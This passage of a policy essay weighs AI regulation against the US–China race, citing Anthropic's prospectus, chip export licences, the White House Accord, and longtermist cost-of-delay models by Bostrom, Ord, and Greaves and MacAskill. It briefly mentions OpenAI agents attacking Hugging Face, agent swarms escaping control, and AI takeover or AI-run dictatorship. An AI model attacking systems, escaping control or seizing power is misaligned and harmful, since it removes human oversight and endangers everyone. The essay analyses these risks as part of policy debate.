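$475 billion ÷ 10 × 90/365 ≈ $12 billion

for 90 days. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would raise the figure to about $20 billion. He also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It could therefore pay its computing bills through a 90-day delay even if it earned nothing, and in reality customers would keep paying for its existing models.

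Anthropic would find a longer slowdown harder to afford. Its customers pay based on how much they use Claude, but much of its computing cost is fixed, so it warned that slow growth could strain its finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, and that it would not pace development alone.

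Amodei is asking Congress to limit the same process that Anthropic tells investors its future depends on. These positions are compatible because a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. But if Congress passes nothing, the prospectus indicates fairly clearly that Anthropic will pursue the process anyway.

### Chip sales and the White House Accord

Government officials who argue that geopolitical rivalry justifies avoiding AI regulation also face choices that test their argument. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November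 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and 32,000 H100s can train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. If all the approved chips were H200s, they could train about 27 such models at once. A sale that raised Chinese compute by a quarter would shorten the American lead by about a month, given the earlier estimate that each doubling is worth 3.25 months. California's law shortens it by a few days at most. An official who believes that every month of that lead matters should have worried much more about the chips than about the law.

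None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so the effect on the lead may be small. But the approvals show how much of the lead the administration was willing to risk for other goals, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

The administration has since moved towards stricter controls. In November the Commerce Department closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also restricted sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of helping to supply China. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure. Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both want to add chip restrictions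 to the annual defence bill.

The US government has sought some of the safety benefits of regulation without compelling anyone. About 17 months after revoking Biden's reporting requirements, Trump created a voluntary review of new models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The White House Accord of September 2026 took the same approach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

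The accord includes internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves. A company could therefore comply by choosing a lenient auditor and an easy test. The accord could still do some good, because a company that has already hired an auditor has less reason to oppose a law requiring one.

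The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's text, in which the signatories call these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and say it might make sense to turn them into law as the technology develops. If the controls are critical to everyone's safety, it is hard to see why companies that didn't sign should be free to ignore them.

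The government has a financial interest in not frightening investors. The New Republic reports that AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026 up to Anthropic's filing. A president who wants share prices to rise would have reason to dislike strict rules even if China had no AI industry.

### Two charges of self-interest

Critics on each side accuse the other side of disguising self-interest as public interest. AI Now argues that the industry uses rivalry with China to avoid regulation. David Sacks argues that established companies use safety rules to hold back smaller ones.

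The documents lend considerable support to AI Now's charge. Technology companies have cited China as a reason to oppose antitrust, privacy and state AI laws, even where China regulated the same thing more strictly. A group that reaches the same conclusion from the same premise on every question probably held the conclusion first. But officials with no shares in AI companies also fear a Chinese lead, so the charge can't explain everyone who uses the argument.

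Sacks's charge has some basis, since fixed costs burden small companies more, but the state frontier laws mostly exempt them. A limit on the pace of development might protect incumbents more, because a law that slowed every leading company equally would keep the front-runner ahead.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is evidence for the second claim. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share listing.

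Karpf's best point is that the evaluators Amodei wants inside each company may hesitate to criticise it if they depend on it for access. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they may also hope for a job there. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit in banks, but those supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf compares the evaluators' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

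Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic, but Sacks wants fewer restrictions, while Karpf wants the government to enforce stronger ones without letting the industry design them. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers Karpf by asking for evaluators and speed limits to be written into law, but he doesn't answer Karpf's objection to a company drafting the rules for its own industry.

An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fires, but smoke alarms still save lives. People should trust a company's unsupported claims less when it stands to profit from them, but its self-interest has no effect on premises that others can check.

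A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. A company that profits from the claim would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing it should raise the listener's confidence only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Now suppose the claim would hurt the company, and the company would make it 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The listener's confidence should rise to 80%. This is why admissions against interest deserve more weight than sales pitches. One such admission was OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

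CCIA's $600 billion estimate and Anthropic's assurance that it can build AI safely come from opposite sides of the dispute, and both deserve little weight without independent support. Epoch AI, however, estimates the size of the American lead independently of both Amodei and Sacks.

### What the public prefers

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Eighty per cent said the government should prioritise keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Nine per cent said it should prioritise developing those capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Republicans favoured the rules almost as strongly as Democrats did.

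This result is more credible because Schmidt's organisation, which sponsored the survey, exists to promote American competitiveness in AI and had little reason to want such a finding. About four in five people in the same survey also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. These answers are consistent if people value the lead but don't think it justifies giving up safety rules.

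The question about rules did not mention China or how much slower development would be. Someone who accepts a delay of a few days might reject one that let China take the lead. The survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face and most of the events of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

A more recent NBC exit poll from the midterm elections found that AI and data centres had strongly influenced the choices of more than half of voters, according to Lau and colleagues. The result suggests that politicians have reason to act on AI, but it doesn't show which policies voters want. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices would count towards the total, even if they had no opinion about safety testing or China.

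## Humanity's long-term interests as a standard for policy

Anthropic's legal duty to consider the long-term benefit of humanity leaves the company free to decide what that benefit is. As a standard for judging AI policy, humanity's long-term interest combines four claims:

1. People everywhere count, so a death in Lagos or Chengdu matters as well as one in Chicago.
2. Future people count, including people who will live centuries from now.
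3. Irreversible losses deserve special weight, because nobody can repair them later.
4. Later generations should keep their options, so people alive now should not fix the world's rulers or values permanently.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The framers of the US Constitution wanted to secure liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity", which includes future Americans but not other future people. A charity that protects African children from malaria values the lives of foreigners without taking any view of the distant future. Someone who cares only about people now alive can still give extinction special weight, because it would kill all of them. A movement that wants to impose its doctrine on the world forever may care a great deal about future people while denying them any choice.

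People tend to treat the four claims as a single idea because they all imply that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects, is bad. Extinction would kill people in every country, prevent future lives, leave nobody to repair the damage and remove every future option. The claims differ on smaller harms and on how much people alive today should give up for safety.

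### The case for counting the future

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the best-known argument at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would say that the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. They are right if we count only the people alive at the time. In a world of 8 billion people, that war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million deaths.

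Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. The survivors of the less destructive war could rebuild, and the Earth could support their descendants for perhaps a billion years. The other war would prevent that future. He expected this to matter to people who want as much happiness as possible and to those who care about science, art and progress towards justice. In a 2019 experiment, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber confirmed his guess about most people's first reaction. They also found that more people agreed with Parfit when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences.

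Bostrom (2003) quantified the argument in "Astronomical Waste". He estimated that humanity loses at least ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. He concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should still put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even though the estimate appears to make an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a late start would lose only a tiny fraction of the potential lives that extinction would.

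Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence added a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle allows a company or country to lead, but not in order to dominate everyone else. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, later listed considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. They argued for sharing the benefits widely partly because the developers of superintelligence would expose everyone on Earth to its risks.

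Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dictatorship. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten. He based his case on the interests of the living and what people owe earlier generations for what they inherited, as well as on the number of future people. He advised making humanity safe first and then taking plenty of time to decide what future it wants, which is a strong version of the claim about keeping options open.

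Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because future people count and may be very numerous. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further, arguing that effects on the far future, which they define as roughly a century or more away, are the most important feature of what people do today.

They compare two ways to spend $100. Bednets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending therefore cuts the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 cuts it by one in a trillion. On their most restrictive estimate, humanity stays on Earth and 100 trillion people are still to come, so $100 saves

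10^14 ÷ 10^12 = 100 lives,

or 4,000 times as many as bednets. Their main estimate of the future population is ten billion times larger.

Some philosophers think it is not bad if happy people never exist. On their view, extinction harms the people it kills but not the descendants they would have had. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship could leave a very large number of people with bad lives. Preventing either outcome would improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, so it matters even on this view.

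Governments have officially accepted some of these claims. On 22 September 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) without a vote, as an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The declaration defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". In it, governments accepted the main responsibility for safeguarding these generations' interests and pledged to reduce the risks of new technologies through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels".

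The declaration is much weaker than longtermism. It never mentions extinction or irreversible loss, and it gives at least as much space to present poverty, inequality and the right to development as to future generations. A government could cite it in support of AI safety rules or of faster access to AI for poor countries. Its only means of enforcement is a review at the General Assembly session that opens in 2028. Still, a government that accepted the text can't easily claim that it has no responsibility to future people.

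### What a delay costs

Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure follows if civilisation could otherwise last at least a billion years, since 1% of a billion is 10 million.

This calculation holds everything else fixed, but a real delay leaves humanity exposed to other dangers such as engineered pandemics. In the model in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity should wait for as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity in that year. Ord's estimates put the risk from all causes other than AI at nearly 7% a century, or about 0.07% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.07 percentage points. Binder found that accepting an AI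 risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

A delay looks more expensive to someone who counts only people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI would have saved every one of them, a year's delay costs

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

of the living. The true cost is lower, because AI would not prevent every death, and new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. Extinction would kill everyone, so a year's delay saves more of the living than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 points.

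| Delay | Cut in risk needed, counting only people now alive | Cut in risk needed, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.09 points | 0.008 points |
| 90 days | 0.18 points | 0.02 points |
| One year | 0.75 points | 0.07 points |
| Two years | 1.5 points | 0.14 points |

Suppose that safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 16.2%, the mean estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a year's delay removes 1.6 percentage points, which is worth it whether we count future people or only the living. If the risk starts at the median estimate of 5%, the delay removes half a point. Someone who counts future people should still accept the delay, but someone who counts only the living should reject it if AI would have saved everyone who died in the meantime.

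Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the second point of view in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, building it at once raises life expectancy when

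(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. In Bostrom's model of timing, the yearly chance of death is *a* before superintelligence and *b* afterwards, and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate *r*. People gain by waiting until the risk has fallen to

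(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *r*).

He sets *a* at 2.5%, which matches 40 years of remaining life, and *b* at 0.07%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and waiting stops being worthwhile at a risk of 18.6%. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
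| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting gains little when safety improves very slowly. When safety improves very quickly, the work is soon done. The longest delays come in between.

Bostrom's death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. An annual death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number, which is lower because much of the world's population is young. At the actual rate of 0.75%, people who start with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait until it reaches 6%, which takes about 11 years rather than the 8 months his rate implies. The right wait within his model is somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

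His result also depends on how people value their remaining years. If they care 3% less about each successive year, the 8-month wait grows to 2.6 years, because a life of many centuries is then worth much less to them. People who expect a far better life after superintelligence have reason to hurry. So do the old and the sick, who may not survive a delay. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier date.

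He expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study that system and use it to help them. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This differs from calls to slow AI research now. It also requires the leading developer to have enough time to pause when deployment is most tempting.

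Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use some of its lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He sees less scope for this if American and Chinese projects are nearly level, but suggests that both might then suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, intensify the rivalry, or become a permanent ban.

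In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom found it shocking that Bostrom, who is known for defending future generations, had left them out. He also guessed, without citing a survey, that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

Bostrom introduced an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that he had planned to analyse the interests of future generations as well, but that this work "might never get done". In a reply that is evidently his, in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse a view that counts only the living, but thought it could be part of a better one. The paper also develops a point from his 2003 essay, that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance speed against safety.

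None of these calculations counts being ahead of China as a benefit in itself. Someone saved by a new drug does not care which country's AI discovered it. In them, rivalry matters only through its effects, for example if a pause in one country lets a less careful developer build superintelligence first.

### Duties to citizens and the right to decide

Many people think that a government owes more to its own citizens than to anyone else. The political philosopher David Miller defends this view in *On Nationality* (1995). He argues that nations are communities whose members have special obligations to one another, somewhat as family members do, and that these obligations help make democracy and the welfare state possible. On this view, an American president who gave equal weight to every person on Earth would be neglecting a duty to Americans.

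Miller still holds that people everywhere have basic rights, and his *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) treats protecting them as a duty that crosses borders. A government's right to build hospitals for its own people first doesn't entitle it to risk foreigners' lives for its own advantage. In a 1988 article on duties to fellow countrymen, Robert Goodin argued that states may tax and conscript their own citizens but not foreigners, so in some respects they have to treat foreigners more carefully. He thought special duties to citizens were really everyone's general duties, divided among states much as a hospital divides patients among doctors.

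Favoring one's own country also makes less difference on existential risk than on most questions. About 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people live in the United States. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 3.4 million American lives on average, so an American government has ample reason to want that even if it ignores the rest of the world. If it valued a foreigner's life at a tenth of an American's, the benefit would be about 3.3 times as large.

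Partiality matters more in judging the harm of losing the AI race. A Chinese lead that made Americans poorer and Chinese people richer would be a loss to a nationalist, but it could be neutral or even good for humanity. Someone who counts everyone equally therefore has to ignore much of what politicians mean by losing the race and can object only to the overall harm of a Chinese lead. Fears of repression and coercion still count, because they concern harm to people in China and elsewhere, not just a loss of American status.

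A different worry is that nobody has the authority to speak for humanity. American voters choose an American government, and no one elected the head of an AI company to look after future generations. People can also appeal to humanity's interests to disguise a claim to power. Haggstrom accuses Amodei of seeing himself as a kind of superhero, and fears that he might start an uncontrollable process without asking anyone.

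Haggstrom asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, since requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban. There is no way to hold that vote worldwide, and future people could not take part in it. Bostrom could answer that people who die during a delay did not consent to the delay either. But a government can usually lift a delay that proves to be a mistake, while the launch of a superintelligence may be impossible to undo. That is a good reason to ask for more consent before an irreversible step than before a temporary rule.

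A government can also consider humanity's interests without claiming to represent humanity, just as a court considers a child's interests without becoming the child's parent. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. The UN declaration likewise left decisions to governments and only took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations.

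### Uncertainty and present harms

Nobody can foresee what effects an AI law will have in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill admit that longtermists in the past could have gone badly wrong. In the Middle Ages, they might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, without thinking to encourage science.

They answer that some effects are easier to predict because they last. If humanity dies out, it will stay extinct. A dictatorship that AI protects from every rebellion might also last a very long time. Preventing either outcome does not require knowing what people will want in the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill add that more pessimistic numbers can reverse their conclusion. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes, then $100 spent on prevention saves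 0.001 lives, and bednets do more good. They consider that combination of numbers unreasonable but acknowledge that the question is contentious.

Their argument also requires a person to care as much about the distant future as about the present. If someone cares 1% less about each successive year, a life a thousand years away counts for about 1/23,000 of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill reject this kind of discounting, as nearly all moral philosophers do, because suffering is just as bad when it happens later.

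The uncertainty is a bigger problem when a policy might backfire. Most people agree that preventing extinction would be good, but rivalry makes it unclear whether a particular slowdown would help. Suppose that a rule has a 51% chance of lowering existential risk by some amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it helps slightly, and that slight benefit becomes enormous when multiplied by trillions of future lives. But nobody can tell 51% from 49% in such a case, and if the true figures were reversed, the same calculation would make the rule appear enormously harmful. However many future lives are at stake, policymakers still need evidence about China's likely response to judge whether a policy would raise or lower the risk.

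A related objection is that longtermists let tiny chances of huge benefits override everything else. Greaves and MacAskill take this objection very seriously, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. They reply that never being guided by such chances also has implausible consequences, and that the chances may not be so small. The second reply is reasonable for AI, because a 5% risk is far higher than the risks that governments regulate in aviation or medicine.

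Masrani argues in *Against longtermism* that a longtermist could justify taking money away from any charity by adjusting the numbers. In the bednet comparison, a small chance of saving trillions of people outweighs almost any help for people alive today. A person who took the comparison literally would fund AI safety research instead of bednets for as long as researchers could use more money, even while children died of malaria.

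Greaves and MacAskill say that the benefits of helping people now are not small in absolute terms, only smaller than the alternative. That will not satisfy the critics in *Scientific American* who want more attention for discrimination and the loss of privacy. But helping present people conflicts less with protecting future people in regulation than in charity. A dollar can go to only one cause, whereas a duty to report serious incidents can reveal both a chatbot that harms children and a swarm of agents that escapes control. The two aims do conflict when lawmakers have limited time or trade one protection for another. If Congress passed rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for cancelling every state law on children's safety, it would sacrifice present people, and a legislator who accepts all four claims could reasonably refuse the trade.

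Longtermists also disagree about what people are obliged to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose one of the best options, provided that it breaks no serious moral rule and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this "an extremely modest principle". Those conditions make it modest, since a government could not use the principle alone to justify killing people or abolishing elections for the sake of the future.

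### Racing for the sake of the future

Anyone who gives irreversible losses special weight has to take permanent dictatorship seriously, and that concern can turn the standard into an argument for racing to develop AI. In a scenario Greaves and MacAskill describe, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first, with a large enough lead to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers keep the ruler in power. Before dying, the ruler hands control to an AI with the same goals, so the dictatorship continues.

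If this is the likely result of losing the race, a person who cares about future generations may want the United States to race harder than a nationalist would. Anthropic and Amodei are both concerned for humanity and want to keep democracies ahead.

But the same concern applies to other permanent losses, and racing could make some of them more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI as one danger and takeover by whichever people control superintelligence as another. Those people could be Americans. The invented numbers below show how to compare the dangers, on the assumption that all of them would be equally bad and that only one can happen:

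| Permanent loss | Chance if the US races | Chance if the US takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 8% | 5% |
| A Chinese dictatorship controls the world | 1% | 3% |
| An American group seizes permanent power | 2% | 1% |
| Total | 11% | 9% |

In this example, precautions triple the chance of a Chinese dictatorship and are still worth taking. If precautions raised that chance to 6%, the total would be 12% and racing would be better. Anyone who considers dictatorship less bad than extinction, because some of its subjects could still live good lives or they might one day free themselves, should give dictatorship less weight.

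The standard therefore does not by itself favour regulation. Under it, a rival's victory is one of several threats to humanity's long-term future, and each policy is judged by how much it changes the total risk. Someone who wants to race for humanity's sake has to estimate the chance that a Chinese lead would become permanent, which is much smaller than the chance that China leads for a few months.

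### What the standard would change in practice

Much of the regulation that longtermists want makes sense even for a government that cares only about its own living citizens. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 3.4 million Americans on average, so it is worth about $34 trillion, roughly what the country produces in a year.

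Even a very small improvement in safety would justify the cheapest rules. Scott Alexander's higher estimate put the cost of safety rules at 2% of the cost of training a model, or $500 million for a model that costs $25 billion. At $10 million a life, the rules would pay for themselves if they saved 50 people on average. Lowering the chance that all Americans die by one in seven million would do that. The calculation leaves out the few days of lead that would be lost, but a supporter would not need to mention future generations to defend the rules.

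Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They also think longtermism should have only a limited role in public policy, because voters would not accept the sacrifices it could require.

National self-interest can even support going slower on AI. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, written when AI agents were a novelty, argued that the United States could lose ground by rushing into AI, because it might suffer mass unemployment and worse political division while China watched and learned from its mistakes. The essay assumed that China was being cautious, which is less certain now that Chinese companies are only a few months behind American ones.

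Citizens' ordinary interests conflict with the long-term standard mainly over long delays. A one-year delay that cuts the risk by half a percentage point could harm living people more than it helps them, but it is well worth it once future people count. A voter with a fatal illness that AI might cure has good reason to oppose such a delay, and a longtermist who supports it should admit that some living people would be worse off.

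The two standards also treat harm abroad differently. Suppose an American company can release a model that finds weaknesses in software. American banks and hospitals have already used early access to repair their systems, but hospitals in poorer countries have not. A government that considers only its citizens might allow the release, while one that considers people everywhere would ask the company to wait or to help the foreign hospitals first.

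The standard would also change how the United States negotiates. A nationalist could object to an agreement that slowed both countries equally and shared medical AI with China, because the United States would give up some relative advantage. Someone who gives weight to Chinese patients' interests would see the sharing as a benefit, and would be readier to accept equal limits if inspectors could verify them. Ord favours this approach. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he now wants a moratorium on superintelligence, a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, and moral norms against the most reckless research.

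People who accept the standard can still disagree with Ord. Amodei rejects a pause but wants speed limits on self-improvement. Bostrom would move quickly at first and pause later, at least for the sake of people now alive. They disagree mostly about how fast safety research progresses and what China would do, and they cannot settle either question by sharing a concern for humanity.

The claim about keeping options open supports rules that neither cost-benefit analysis nor fear of extinction clearly requires. If a government replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, its present citizens might welcome the savings, but later citizens would inherit a state they could not resist. A law that kept people in those jobs would cost money every year and would not slow AI development.
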